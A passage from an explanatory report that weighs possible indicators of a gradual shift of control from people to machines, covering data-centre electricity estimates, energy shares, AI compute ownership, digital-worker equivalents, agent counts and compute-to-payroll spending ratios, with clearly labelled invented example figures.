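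HANPP alone does not show whether an ecosystem has been damaged. *Breaching planetary boundaries* (2025) tries to address this by mapping HANPP for every year since 1600 and setting local damage thresholds through comparison with independent indicators of ecosystem health. It also pairs HANPP with a separate measure of ecological disruption, and concludes that over half of the world's land has suffered critical losses. An indicator of machine control would need a similar comparison with independent evidence that people had lost influence.

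### The same account for electricity

No one appears to have published a machine version of HANPP, but electricity is a natural place to try one. Data centres can stand for machines in the middle sense, meaning computing equipment, and everyone else who uses the grid takes the place of the other species. The account then becomes:

machine appropriation = electricity other users would have without data centres − electricity they have now

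As with plants, this equals direct use plus a loss:

machine appropriation = electricity data centres use + supply lost because of them

The loss has to mean a fall in total supply, because including the electricity that data centres consume would count the same units twice. Supply could fall if, for example, data centres took the last available grid connections and a planned solar farm could not connect. It could also rise if the data centres' owners paid for new power stations.

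The figures below are invented and describe two regions that would each have 1,000 gigawatt-hours a year without data centres. In the first region, data centres block a solar farm, while in the second they bring new power stations.

| Invented figures, gigawatt-hours a year | Blocked solar farm | New power stations | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supply without data centres | 1,000 | 1,000 | Model |
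| Actual supply | 980 | 1,050 | Meter |
| Data-centre use | 60 | 60 | Meter |
| Left for other users | 920 | 990 | Meter |
| Supply lost | 20 | −50 | Model |
| Machine appropriation | 80 (8%) | 10 (1%) | Meter and model |

Data centres use about 6 percent of actual supply in both regions, so meters alone would make the regions look almost identical. But other users lose 80 gigawatt-hours in the first region and only 10 in the second, a difference that the counterfactual baseline reveals and an ordinary share of consumption misses. The second region resembles Asia's cropland, where extra growth offsets part of the harvest.

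The method's weakness is that its result depends heavily on the baseline, the one row that nobody can meter. Suppose that in the second region the electricity company would have built half of the new capacity anyway. The baseline then rises by 2.5 percent, to 1,025 gigawatt-hours, and machine appropriation more than triples, from 10 to 35 gigawatt-hours. A 2.5 percent rise in the plant baseline, with the remaining growth held constant, would raise the human share only from 24 to about 26 percent. The method works best when the group already takes a large part of the total, so it would be least reliable in the early years of a gradual shift.

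Electricity also lacks the natural ceiling that makes plant growth a good denominator. Sunlight, water, soil and land area limit how much can grow, so what one species takes is largely unavailable to the rest. People can build more power stations, however, and how many they would have built without data centres is harder to model than plant growth because it depends on prices, planning rules and politics.

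### Who directs the use

HANPP treats humanity as a single user. A landlord's estate and a farmers' cooperative with the same crops and yields have the same HANPP, although their workers have very different degrees of control over the land. If software chose every crop in Iowa, drove every tractor and sold the grain, HANPP there would change only if the yields did. HANPP would also attribute the use of a forest that fuels a power station for data centres entirely to humans.

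An extension called embodied HANPP gives some information about who benefits. It assigns the plant growth that people take to the products made from it, and then to the countries that consume those products. *Product level dataset on embodied human appropriation of net primary production* (Roux, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2023) provides the data to trace these flows through trade, so plant growth taken in Brazil to feed European pigs counts towards Europe's consumption.

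An electricity account could use the same method and assign each data centre's power to the customers who buy its services. If a growing share went to services bought only by other automated businesses, that would be a reason to look more closely at who still benefited from the electricity. Determining whether anyone could redirect it would require different evidence, such as who may change the software's goals or cut off its power, and whether they have ever managed to do so.

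## The machine share of energy use

A human body uses about 100 watts, so 8.2 billion people use about 820 gigawatts, or 7,200 terawatt-hours (TWh) a year. One terawatt-hour is a billion kilowatt-hours. The world's primary energy use, meaning energy as first taken from nature, was about 177,000 TWh in 2024, according to Our World in Data's *How much energy do data centers and artificial intelligence use?* (2026). If everything that runs on fuel or electricity counts as a machine, machines use about 96 percent of the energy that they and human bodies use together, but their share is tiny under the narrower senses of "machine".

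| Sense of "machine" | Energy in a year | Total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wide: all powered equipment | 177,000 TWh | Primary energy plus human metabolism | 96% |
| Middle: data centres | 485 TWh | World electricity | 1.5% |
| Narrow: AI-focused data centres | 155 TWh | World electricity | 0.5% |

Electricity is only about a fifth of primary energy, so AI's share of all energy is smaller than its share of electricity. Our World in Data estimates it at 0.1 to 0.2 percent. Someone could accurately quote 96 percent to alarm an audience or a number hundreds of times smaller to calm it.

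The figures for data centres also have imprecise boundaries. They leave out phones, laptops and office computers, which are machines in the middle sense wherever they are. Ordinary data centres run some AI too, and the distinction between them and AI-focused ones is not clear.

### What the 96 percent contains

The wide share barely changes with the choice of statistics. The Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy* (2026) puts total energy supply in 2025 at just over 600 exajoules (about 167,000 TWh), which still gives a share of 96 percent.

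The machine share of energy use depends heavily on what counts as machine use. A gas boiler that warms a flat is counted, though the warmth is for the people inside, and so is a wood fire. Vaclav Smil's reconstruction of past energy use puts the world's total in 1800 at about 5,650 TWh, nearly all of it from burning wood and other plant matter. The billion people alive then ate about 880 TWh of food. Counting all the fuel as machine use gives machines 87 percent of fuel and food combined, in a world with very few steam engines. Coal supplied only about 100 TWh, and counting it as the only fuel lowers the share to 10 percent.

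The sum also counts fuel when it is extracted but food when it is eaten, after losses in farming, livestock and cooking. The plant growth that people appropriate, which Matej and colleagues estimate at 11.7 billion tonnes of carbon in 2020, would be a closer match for primary energy. Plants contain roughly 10 kilowatt-hours of energy per kilogram of carbon, so this growth amounts to about 117,000 TWh. Using it in place of food eaten lowers the machine share by 36 percentage points, to 60 percent. This overstates the human share, because the estimate includes timber, as well as plant growth that never occurred.

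The machine share of energy use, as usually calculated, is already 96 percent, so it has almost no room to rise. To reach 99 percent, machines would have to use four times as much energy as they do today while the population stayed the same. Even a complete loss of human control would barely change the share.

### From muscle to engines

Engines took over most physical work long ago, and the United States kept good records of the change. The Census Bureau's *Historical Statistics of the United States* (1975) totals the rated horsepower of the country's power sources, from mules and waterwheels to car engines, but excludes human workers.

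| Year | Work animals (million horsepower) | All sources (million horsepower) | Animals' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1850 | 6 | 8.5 | 70% |
| 1900 | 19 | 64 | 29% |
| 1920 | 22 | 453 | 5% |
| 1950 | 7 | 4,754 | 0.1% |

Cars and lorries make up most of the total from 1920 on, and they spend most of their time parked, so the table overstates how much work engines did. The direction of change is still clear. The number of animals was still growing in 1900, but their share fell sharply because engines multiplied much faster.

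In 1940, the American designer Buckminster Fuller used a map for the magazine *Fortune* to express the world's energy use in "energy slaves", each equal to the physical work one person could do in a year. He set that work at 150,000 foot-pounds a day for 250 days and assumed that machines turned 4 percent of their energy into useful work. He calculated that there were about 37 billion energy slaves, or 17 for every person alive, and that more than half of them were in the United States.

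Fuller assumed wasteful machines and a weak worker, who produces about 7 watts over an eight-hour shift. A fit labourer can sustain perhaps 75 watts. The Energy Institute's review includes an estimate that two-thirds of today's energy supply is lost as heat. Using the remaining third and a 75-watt labourer, the world now has about 390 billion energy slaves, or 48 per person. The unit is better for conveying scale than for measurement, because some of this useful energy heats homes and melts steel, which no number of labourers could do by hand.

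The term "energy slave" also implies that people control the machines, since an owner expects a slave to obey. Enslaved people resisted, escaped and revolted, which engines do not do, so the assumption of obedience fits engines better than it fitted people. A lorry driver's body runs on 100 watts, but the driver controls a 300,000-watt engine with the steering wheel, the brake and the key.

Engines did not end people's bargaining power, because people still had to fuel and tend them. In the winter of 1973–74, British coal miners cut production, the government restricted most businesses to three days of electricity a week, and the prime minister called an election over the dispute and lost office. Machines in the wide sense then used well over 95 percent of Britain's energy, and a few hundred thousand miners had the leverage to stop the country only because it ran on coal.

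If AI ran the mines and power stations, miners would lose their leverage, but the energy statistics would not change, because the same furnaces would burn the same coal.

### Estimating the electricity that data centres use

The totals of 485 and 155 TWh come from the International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body based in Paris. Spencer, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Key Questions on Energy and AI*, explain how the agency arrives at its estimates. Companies publish patchy data on their data centres, so the IEA starts from the number of servers that manufacturers ship and estimates how many are running and how hard they work:

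average server power = (maximum power − idle power) × utilisation + idle power

A server that draws 10 kilowatts at full load and 2 when idle averages 6 kilowatts at 50 percent utilisation. The IEA scales this up to include the building's cooling, lighting and power supply. In 2025 the world's data centres drew 1.38 watts for every watt that reached the computing equipment, so this server would add about 8.3 kilowatts to demand.

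A server adds to the electricity total even while idle. The total also depends on shipment data, and an error in that data would distort both the total and a count of chips in the same direction. Agreement between the two is therefore weaker confirmation than it seems.

Data centres used 17 percent more electricity in 2025 than in 2024, while the world's total demand rose by 3 percent, according to the IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*. AI-focused centres used 50 percent more. The IEA expects data centres to use about 950 TWh in 2030, roughly 3 percent of the world's electricity. Spencer and colleagues project that AI-focused centres will use 465 TWh of that, three times what they use now. Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026) reported a similar outlook in November.

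The agency's other scenarios for 2030 range from 833 TWh if people adopt AI more slowly to 1,008 TWh if they adopt it faster. This range is narrow because shortages limit how quickly anyone can build. Electrical transformers take two to three years to arrive, grid connections in many places take five to ten, and memory chips may stay scarce until late 2027. The range for 2035 is wider, from 942 to 1,637 TWh.

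### Why S&P Global's total is higher

The Energy Institute gives a figure of 788 TWh for 2025, about 60 percent above the IEA's, using data from the analysis firm S&P Global. Our World in Data attributes up to two-thirds of the gap to cryptocurrency mining, which probably uses 150 to 200 TWh a year and which only S&P Global includes. The rest probably comes from a difference in method. S&P Global starts from the installed capacity of data centres and assumes how much of it is in use, whereas the IEA tries to estimate the equipment's consumption more directly. Neither publishes enough detail to fully explain the gap.

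A computer that mines bitcoin is a machine in the middle sense but is unrelated to AI. S&P Global's total therefore suits the middle sense better, and as a measure of AI it would also reflect changes in the bitcoin price. The two series are much closer in trend, with S&P Global's total growing by 92 percent from 2020 to 2025 and the IEA's by 80 percent. Their projections differ more. S&P Global's *multidimensional energy future* includes a scenario in which data centres use 1,550 TWh in 2030, one and a half times the figure in the highest IEA scenario.

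World averages also hide how unevenly data centres are spread. Rice University's *Global energy demand hits record high, raising new questions for energy policy* reports that they use about 5 percent of electricity in the United States according to the IEA, or 6.6 percent according to S&P Global. The share is above 20 percent in Ireland and above 25 percent in Virginia.

This spread allows a crude test of whether the machine share of energy use tracks the loss of human control. If it did, Virginians should have lost far more control than people in states with hardly any data centres, and there is no obvious sign that they have. The test is not quite fair, because servers in Virginia work for customers all over the world, who would share any loss of influence. But this is also a problem for the indicator, because a region's electricity figures cannot show whose influence is at stake.

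### Brains and AI centres

A human brain uses about 20 watts, so all human brains together use 164 gigawatts. AI-focused data centres averaged about 18 gigawatts in 2025, or 11 percent as much. If their consumption kept growing by 50 percent a year, they would match the brains in about 2031. At the slower pace of the IEA's central projection, continued beyond 2030, they would do so in about 2035.

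A watt supports different amounts of thinking in a brain and in an AI system. A brain gets about as much thinking from a watt as it did ten thousand years ago, while AI gets more every year. Spencer and colleagues report that the performance per watt of leading AI chips has improved by 30 to 40 percent a year, and cite research finding that the computation needed for a given level of language-model performance halved about every eight months. Together, these trends mean AI gets nearly four times as much from a watt each year. If both held until 2031, which is far from certain, a watt of AI power would do over a thousand times as much as in 2025. Equality in watts could therefore come years before or after equality in thinking, depending on how much thinking AI got from a watt at the start, and nobody has a good way to measure that.

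Both totals include power that isn't used for thought. Brains also control breathing and use power during sleep, and the AI centres' 18 gigawatts include power for cooling and idle servers.

Influence is even less closely tied to energy use. A prime minister's brain uses the same 20 watts as a prisoner's. Kauf (2026) points out in *Powering the Digital Economy* that the electricity data centres use today could generate more text than all the world's adults could read in a year. At 0.3 watt-hours for a simple answer, that electricity could produce about 540 answers a day for every person alive. Most of that text would influence nobody, because nobody would have time to read it. But the output of software agents that place orders or change files has effects whether or not anyone reads it.

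### More tasks from the same electricity

AI's electricity use is the product of two numbers that are moving fast in opposite directions:

electricity use = number of tasks × electricity per task

The IEA finds that the electricity AI uses per task has recently fallen at least tenfold a year, faster than any other efficiency gain in the history of energy. Google reported a 33-fold fall for text prompts to its Gemini models in the year to May 2025. At a tenfold rate, AI could take on ten times as many tasks every year with no change in its electricity use, so measuring electricity alone would miss the growth.

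AI's electricity use has been rising, partly because cheaper AI attracts more use. Economists call this the Jevons paradox, after William Stanley Jevons, who noticed in 1865 that better steam engines had led Britain to burn more coal. People are also giving AI more demanding work. Spencer and colleagues estimate that a short text from a medium-sized model takes 0.05 watt-hours of electricity at the chip, while a task that an AI agent reasons through in several steps takes about 50, a thousand times as much. The 50 percent growth of 2025 could therefore reflect fifteen times as many tasks of the old kind, each using a tenth of the electricity, or a modest number of new tasks for agents. Data on total consumption are not enough to distinguish between these very different developments.

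AI systems may need little electricity to influence people's lives. Suppose an AI system made one carefully reasoned decision about every person on Earth every day, such as whether to approve a loan, a visa or a hospital appointment. At 50 watt-hours each, these decisions would use 150 TWh a year, slightly less than AI-focused data centres used in 2025. Another tenfold gain in efficiency would cut this to 15 TWh, or about 0.05 percent of the world's electricity.

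The uses of this electricity are only partly known. Spencer and colleagues calculate that 10 billion chatbot queries a day, about as many as all internet searches, would need only 3.6 TWh a year, even at a high estimate of 1 watt-hour each. That is under 1 percent of what data centres use. Most of the planned capacity must be for something else, such as training, video or agents, but the companies that publish figures per query do not publish this breakdown. Agents can run continuously with no user waiting for a reply, so the share of AI electricity used for such unattended work would be a more relevant measure of control than the total. It would still be imperfect, because a machine can run unattended, as a dishwasher does, without raising concerns about control.

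### Electricity for half of the world's work

A model published online in 2026 starts from the other end and asks how much electricity AI would need to do half as much work as the whole human workforce, whether it replaced people or added to what they do. It works backwards from prices:

electricity per workday = tokens × price per token × share spent on running the AI × electricity's share of that cost ÷ price of electricity

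The central assumptions are that an AI uses about 12 million tokens to do eight hours of human work and that tokens cost $1.40 per million, for a total of roughly $17. About 60 percent of this pays for running the AI. Electricity is 12 percent of the running cost, or about $1.20, which buys 20 kilowatt-hours at 6 cents each. By comparison, a worker's brain uses 0.16 kilowatt-hours in eight hours, and the average person in the European Union accounts for 17 kilowatt-hours of electricity a day, including industrial use.

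Half of the world's work would then need around 11,000 TWh a year, about a third of the electricity the world now generates. If power companies increased annual generation by 1,000 TWh each year and gave all of the increase to AI, they would need eleven years to supply that much.

The first version of the model gave a far higher estimate because it assumed 140 million tokens per workday at $5 per million, or $700. A reader then pointed the author to data on real analysts' tasks carried out by Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.7, which used far fewer tokens at a much lower effective price. The revision cut the estimated cost of a workday, and with it the estimated electricity use, about fortyfold. Under the old figures, with the other assumptions unchanged, the same amount of work would have required about 14 times the world's electricity.

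One comment was enough to cut the estimate fortyfold, so it is not yet a forecast, and the author does not present it as one. The tasks in the new data may be unusually easy to hand to AI, and harder work could need many more tokens. Prices are also an unreliable guide to electricity use, since some providers may sell below cost. The model is more useful for showing that electricity use is a poor measure of how much work machines do. If AI became ten times as efficient, doing half of the world's work would take 1,100 TWh, not much more than the 950 TWh that the IEA already expects data centres to use in 2030. Data centres could therefore use 3 or 4 percent of the world's electricity whether AI mostly ran chatbots and made video clips or did half of all work.

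### Using energy and directing it

An AI system can also direct far more energy than it uses. Software that balances a national grid might run on a few servers yet control where gigawatts of power go. The IEA estimates that proven uses of AI in factories, buildings and elsewhere could save over 13 exajoules (about 3,600 TWh) a year by 2035, more than seven times what data centres use now. If AI took over these systems and ran them well, the world would use less energy than it otherwise would.

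AI's 0.5 percent share of electricity use does not show that its influence is small, because control requires little energy. Human bodies use 4 percent of the energy in the wide-sense sum, and people have steered the other 96 percent. A more relevant measure would be the share of the world's energy that passes through equipment whose settings AI can change without a person's approval, but no one appears to have published one. This measure would also count a household thermostat that learns its owner's habits, so it would need a companion figure on whether operators can still switch to manual control.

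Energy figures are more informative about absolute disempowerment, the loss of the means to live. A useful measure is the electricity available per person, excluding what data centres use. World generation rose by about 800 TWh in 2025, and data centres used around 70 TWh of the increase. After allowing for population growth, this left about 1.5 percent more electricity per person for all other uses. Global demand is on course to grow by 3.6 percent in 2026, according to the IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate*. If the amount left per person fell for several years while data centres kept expanding, that would be a warning, though an average could hide households that were already getting less.

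Another sign is whether people can still refuse to supply the power. Spencer and colleagues describe several refusals. In the Canadian province of Alberta, data centre developers asked for 16 gigawatts of connections, more than the province's peak demand, and the grid operator temporarily capped them at 1.2 gigawatts. Singapore stopped approving new projects in 2019 and has only recently invited applications for another 200 megawatts. In the United States, 20 projects worth $98 billion were blocked or delayed in a single quarter of 2025, amid concern over their local effects. Some developers are now building their own gas-fired power stations because grid connections take so long, and by 2030 these stations may supply 15 to 27 gigawatts, mostly in the United States. Data centres with their own power stations still need permits and fuel, but a grid operator has much less say over those that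 can run without the grid.

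## Computing power compared with human labour

By the end of 2025, chipmakers had sold AI chips with the combined computing power of about 20 million Nvidia H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Computing power, or compute, measures how many operations chips can perform rather than how much electricity they use. Researchers have converted compute into an equivalent number of human workers, and compared what companies spend on it with what they pay their staff. If institutions look after people because they need their work, comparing machines with human labour is more relevant than comparing them with forests. The comparison with labour requires an exchange rate between machine and human work, and available rates differ by a factor of several hundred.

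### The stock of chips

An H100-equivalent is a unit of theoretical maximum computing speed. Epoch AI's public database *AI Chip Sales* calculates it by dividing the maximum number of 8-bit operations (simple calculations with low-precision numbers) a chip can do per second by the H100's maximum, then multiplying by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 can do about 2.3 times as many of these operations per second as an H100, so a million TPUv7s count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The database covers chips designed by Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei, and most of its estimates could be too high or too low by a factor of about 1.5.

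The database counts chips on delivery, but installing them takes time. Epoch AI estimates that 12 to 16 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents were running at the end of 2025, depending on whether the delay is two quarters or one.

Emberson reports in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that total capacity has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022. A newer figure from Epoch AI covers only the computing power that companies add each quarter, which has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. These additions grew roughly sixfold in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT. If they keep growing 2.5-fold a year, growth in total capacity will slow towards the same rate, because each year's sales would make up about 60 percent of everything ever sold. With so many of the chips this new, the database can ignore retired ones for now. If sales levelled off, it would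 soon be counting many chips that no longer worked.

An AI agent's speed depends on memory and the connections between chips as well as on how many operations the chips can perform per second. In the past year, the capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold, while 8-bit operations grew 2.6-fold, according to Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*. Measuring computing power in H100-equivalents therefore misses much of the recent growth in the computing most likely to replace office work.

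### Owners and users

Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* reports that Google alone owned about a quarter, or 5 million H100-equivalents. Since 2022, 72 percent of AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*.

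The five companies would own 71 percent whether their executives made every decision themselves or approved whatever an AI system recommended. A rising share shows that power over an important resource is moving from many people to a few, which is a serious concern but a different one from power moving to machines. Concentration could also help people keep control, because a government that wanted to restrict a dangerous use of AI could start with five companies instead of five thousand, although those five would be richer and harder to overrule.

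The owner of a chip often does not decide what it does. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) explains that Anthropic and OpenAI mostly rent their compute from cloud companies. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year to rent an entire data centre of about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of another, from xAI, a competing AI company. The deal let Anthropic decide what the chips did, but xAI still owned them, so a table of chip ownership would not show the change.

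The five AI developers with the most compute probably used less than half of the world's total at the end of 2025. Some of the rest runs recommender systems, which choose the posts and adverts that people see online. Outside estimates suggest that these systems used about half of Meta's AI compute in mid-2025. No human workforce could choose posts individually for billions of people, so converting this compute into a number of workers would make little sense. Recommender systems may still have more influence on what people believe than millions of automated office workers would.

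### From tokens to digital workers

In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated how many human workers OpenAI's chips could match on tasks that AI was already able to do. The calculation is a division:

digital workers = tokens produced per day ÷ tokens per human workday

Epoch AI estimated the tokens produced per day in two ways, the first of which started from OpenAI's hardware. OpenAI had about 1.1 million H100-equivalents and used 44 percent of them, or 480,000, to run its models, and the rest for training and experiments. Chips in practice run well below their maximum speed, so Epoch AI assumed 5 to 30 percent of it, which gave about 10^25 operations a day. A model does about two operations per token for each parameter (a number learned in training) that it activates, and GPT-5, OpenAI's main model at the time, probably activated 50 to 300 billion. Each token therefore took 100 to 600 billion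 operations, so the chips could produce roughly 10 to 100 trillion tokens a day.

The second estimate started from usage. ChatGPT sent about 4 billion messages a day, which at an assumed 4,000 tokens each makes 16 trillion tokens a day. Other companies' software that uses OpenAI's models directly added perhaps a quarter more, for a total of 20 trillion. Epoch AI combined the two estimates into a median of 19 trillion.

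The number of tokens in a human workday is harder to estimate, because people think much more than they write. Epoch AI assumed that people think at 380 words a minute, which comes to about 180,000 words, or 240,000 tokens, in eight hours. Dividing 19 trillion tokens by 240,000 gives about 80 million digital workers.

This assumes that a token from GPT-5 is worth as much as a token of human thought. To avoid that assumption, Epoch AI also used tests by METR, an organisation that rates the tasks AI can complete by how long they take people. GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and 1 million tokens on a software task that takes a person an hour. An eight-hour day of such tasks would use 0.8 to 8 million tokens, which gives an estimate of 2.4 to 24 million digital workers.

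Epoch AI's combined median is 7 million, with a 90 percent interval from 400,000 to around 300 million. The top of the interval is 750 times the bottom. The model of AI's electricity needs that used 12 million tokens per workday, and 140 million in its first version, would give still lower counts:

| Basis for one human workday | Tokens | Digital workers at 19 trillion tokens a day |
|---|---|---|
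| Speed of human thought | 240,000 | 79 million |
| Software tasks, fewest tokens | 800,000 | 24 million |
| Software tasks, most tokens | 8 million | 2.4 million |
| Electricity model, revised | 12 million | 1.6 million |
| Electricity model, first version | 140 million | 140,000 |

The last two rows may be too low. The revised model's low price per token suggests that its token count includes text the AI reads, which is cheaper to process than text it writes. The 19 trillion tokens, however, are mostly text that GPT-5 wrote. Still, the same day's work on the same chips could count as the work of 140,000 people or 79 million.

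### Dividing by a brain

An older method divides the chips' operations by those of a human brain instead of counting tokens. Epoch AI uses a common assumption of 10^15 operations per second for a brain, or 8.64 × 10^19 a day. Dividing OpenAI's 10^25 operations by the daily figure gives about 116,000 workers. Epoch AI rounds this to 100,000 and calls it about 500 times smaller than its own estimate, but that estimate, 7 million, is only about 60 times 116,000.

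Even the 60-fold gap overstates the disagreement, because the brain-based method assumes a 24-hour working day and the token method assumes eight hours. Using eight hours for both would raise the brain-based count to about 350,000, just below the 400,000 at the bottom of Epoch AI's interval, and cut the gap to 20-fold. The brain figure is a guess, since nobody knows how many computer operations would reproduce what a brain does, or whether it makes sense to compare a brain with software that works so differently.

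### What would move the count

Epoch AI's count of 7 million applies only to tasks AI can do. Jobs usually include other tasks that AI cannot do, and Epoch AI did not claim that OpenAI could replace 7 million employees. Seven million would be more than three times the staff of the world's largest employer, but well under 1 percent of the world's workforce. If the tasks were AI research, it would be roughly 700 times the staff of the leading AI companies, which employed only around 10,000 people in total.

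The count can also fall as AI becomes more capable. Suppose a new model can solve harder problems because it reasons for longer, using ten times as many tokens to do an hour of human work. OpenAI's chips would then represent a tenth as many digital workers, even though its AI could take over more jobs. A model that gave shorter answers would raise the count without being able to do anything new.

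Figures for companies' own use of AI raise the same difficulty. Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in a month. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* converts this to about 1 million output tokens per employee per day, based on some assumptions about how many of the tokens were input. If a human workday is equivalent to 240,000 tokens, each employee had the help of about four digital workers, but if it is equivalent to 8 million, each had the help of only an eighth of one. It is unclear from either estimate whether the employees directed the AI closely or accepted whatever it produced.

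Scaling up to the whole world widens the range. Epoch AI calculates that Nvidia's newest chips in use at the end of 2025, which made up roughly 40 percent of the world's AI compute, could have produced between 500 million and 20 billion tokens a second running Kimi K2.6, a large Chinese model. The rate depends mainly on how much text each request contains. At 240,000 to 8 million tokens per workday, this corresponds to between 5 million and 7 billion workers.

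### Counting agents by the hour

A more recent estimate counts agents, which avoids the question of what a token is worth. An agent here means one continuously running session of a model. Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, started from projected shipments of high-bandwidth memory, a scarce component of AI chips, for 2025 to 2027. They calculated how many of Nvidia's GB300 chips this memory could supply and multiplied that by the number of agents one chip can run at once.

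Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* summarises the result as 33 to 171 million agents using the most capable models. An agent that runs all 168 hours of the week works as long as 4.2 full-time employees, who each work about 40 hours. The agents would match the weekly hours of about 140 to 700 million employees. For comparison, the United States has about 100 million knowledge workers, whose jobs mainly involve handling information.

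The choice of model affects the number of agents far more than the uncertainty in memory shipments does. According to Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, the same chips could run 30 to 60 million agents based on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, or 1.9 billion based on the cheaper DeepSeek V4 Pro. Stewart also reports that the cost of a fixed level of AI performance has been falling about 13-fold a year. A rising number of agents could therefore mean more machines, more efficient software or a switch to weaker models, and only some of these would increase AI's ability to replace people.

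Hours are an awkward unit for measuring software's work. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, published in 2025, projects that a leading AI company will run about a million copies of a superintelligent AI in late 2027, each thinking 50 times as fast as a human. That is 1 million workers by headcount, 50 million after adjusting for speed of thought, and 210 million after also counting work on nights and weekends. None of these figures accounts for the AI's greater intelligence, which would presumably matter more than its speed.

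The estimates of 7 million digital workers in 2025 and 140 to 700 million in 2027 don't form a trend because they measure different things. The earlier estimate covered the chips that one company used to run its models and was an attempt to measure equivalent work. The later one covers nearly all new AI hardware over three years and measures hours.

Li and Bye also warn that there may not be enough demand for so many agents. Running agents for paying customers on only 20 percent of the hardware would bring in $2.6 to $5.3 trillion a year at current prices. Leading AI developers' revenue is on course to reach about $1 trillion by the end of 2027, if its recent fivefold annual growth continues. On those figures, customers would buy only a fifth to two-fifths of that capacity. The rest could sit idle, serve the AI companies' own research, or become so cheap that people found new uses for it.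 The estimate therefore shows how many agents could run, but most of them may never do paid work.

### When the AI bill is larger than the payroll

Computing power and human labour can be compared by what companies pay for each. A company that spends more on AI than on staff has at least decided that the AI is worth buying. In Axios' *AI can cost more than human workers now* (April 2026), Bryan Catanzaro, a vice president at Nvidia, said that his team's compute cost far more than its employees. Axios also reported that Uber had used up its AI budget for the whole year.

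Catanzaro's team researches deep learning, the method behind modern AI, at a company that makes the chips for it. Such teams use huge amounts of compute for experiments that nobody ever did by hand. Spending more on compute than on salaries does not suggest that these researchers are losing control of their field, just as an expensive telescope does not suggest that astronomers are losing control of astronomy.

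Uber's case is closer to ordinary business. The company responded by capping AI spending at $1,500 a month per employee, according to Rogelberg (2026), in *Tokens are getting cheaper, but companies are spending even more on AI*. That is $18,000 a year, well below the pay of an American software engineer. The consultancy Bain believes in a large shift, but still expects companies eventually to spend about 70 percent of their operating budget on people and 30 percent on tokens.

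Spending on AI can also reduce spending on people even when AI does none of their work. Fortune reported that Meta planned to lay off about 8,000 employees, a tenth of its workforce, partly to "offset the other investments" it was making. If a company cut staff to pay for chips, its AI spending would rise sharply relative to pay, whether or not the chips took over any of the jobs. The employees lose their income and influence either way, but if AI hasn't taken over their work, the company still needs that work done and may have to hire again.

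Price changes also make AI spending harder to interpret. The cost of renting AI chips rose by about 30 percent in 2026 because demand exceeded supply, which would have raised companies' AI bills even if they had used no more AI. Some figures also rely on prices that were never paid. OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents has been doubling roughly every month, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, but this figure values the use at the prices OpenAI charges its customers, which it does not charge itself.

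### Capital spending compared with American pay

The writer Dror Poleg publishes a national version of this comparison in *Compute-to-Labor Ratio*. He divides the combined capital spending of Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet (Google's parent company), Meta and Oracle over four quarters by the total compensation of US employees over the same period. He calls the result a scale comparison and says it does not mean that machines directly replace the payroll.

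The value depends on how annual spending is calculated. Until November 2026, Poleg multiplied the latest quarter's spending by four. The new method adds up the past four quarters. If a company spent $100, $120, $140 and $160 billion in successive quarters, the old method would give $640 billion and the new one $520 billion. When spending is growing rapidly, the old method always overstates what companies actually spent over the past year.

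*AI Capex Arms Race* puts the largest cloud companies' capital spending in 2026 at $690 billion. That is roughly 4 percent of what US employees earn in a year, which is around $16 trillion including benefits. But the two amounts differ in ways that make the percentage hard to interpret.

Wages pay for work done this year, while a chip bought this year will keep working for several more, so a fair comparison spreads the investment over the chips' lifetime. Over five or six years, $690 billion becomes $115 to $140 billion a year, or less than 1 percent of US pay, before electricity and other running costs. Without this adjustment, the ratio would also fall sharply if companies stopped buying chips, even if the chips already installed were taking over more work. Rent is more comparable to wages because it covers the chips, the electricity and the owner's profit for the period in which the chips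 run, so dividing rent by pay would give a more meaningful ratio. Epoch AI puts Anthropic's bill for computing and infrastructure at almost $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026, most of it for rented capacity.

The five companies also build data centres in many countries and sell their services worldwide, while the denominator covers only US workers. An AI system that answers customers' calls in Manila adds to the numerator, although the denominator never included the pay of call-centre workers there. The numerator leaves out Chinese companies and smaller cloud providers, but includes everything else the five companies build, such as Amazon's warehouses.

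Much of the money spent on machines goes to wages. When Microsoft buys a chip, part of the price goes to Nvidia's engineers, and part of the cost of a data centre goes to the electricians who wire it. The wages of those who work in the United States count in both the numerator and the denominator of the ratio. Most of the rest goes to shareholders, suppliers and lenders, who are people or are owned by people. The ratio compares two ways that money reaches people, neither of which gives machines any income, so it is a clue to which people benefit.

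Poleg has published related charts with similar warnings. *Hyperscaler Capex per Employee* puts Meta's capital spending in 2025 at about $884,000 per employee, the highest of four large companies. *Is AI Spending Replacing Hiring?* reports that four such companies have raised their capital spending fivefold since 2021 while their headcount has grown by 3 percent. These figures do not show that the companies bought chips instead of hiring people. The companies sell much of this computing power to others, so the jobs it affects may be anywhere, and they had hired heavily in the years before.

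### Why more compute can earn less

Even a perfectly matched ratio of compute spending to labour spending could fall while machines took over more work, because spending is quantity times price, and the price of compute falls as its quantity grows. Whether the ratio rises or falls depends on how easily compute can replace labour.

Economists use the elasticity of substitution, *s*, to measure how easily compute and labour can replace each other. If compute becomes 1 percent cheaper relative to labour, companies use about *s* percent more of it relative to labour. *s* is high when either can do the job, as when a publisher can use a translator or an AI for the same manual. It is low when the job requires both, as when an AI drafts contracts but a lawyer has to check every one.

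A standard formula for output *Y*, produced with compute *C* and labour *L*, keeps this elasticity constant:

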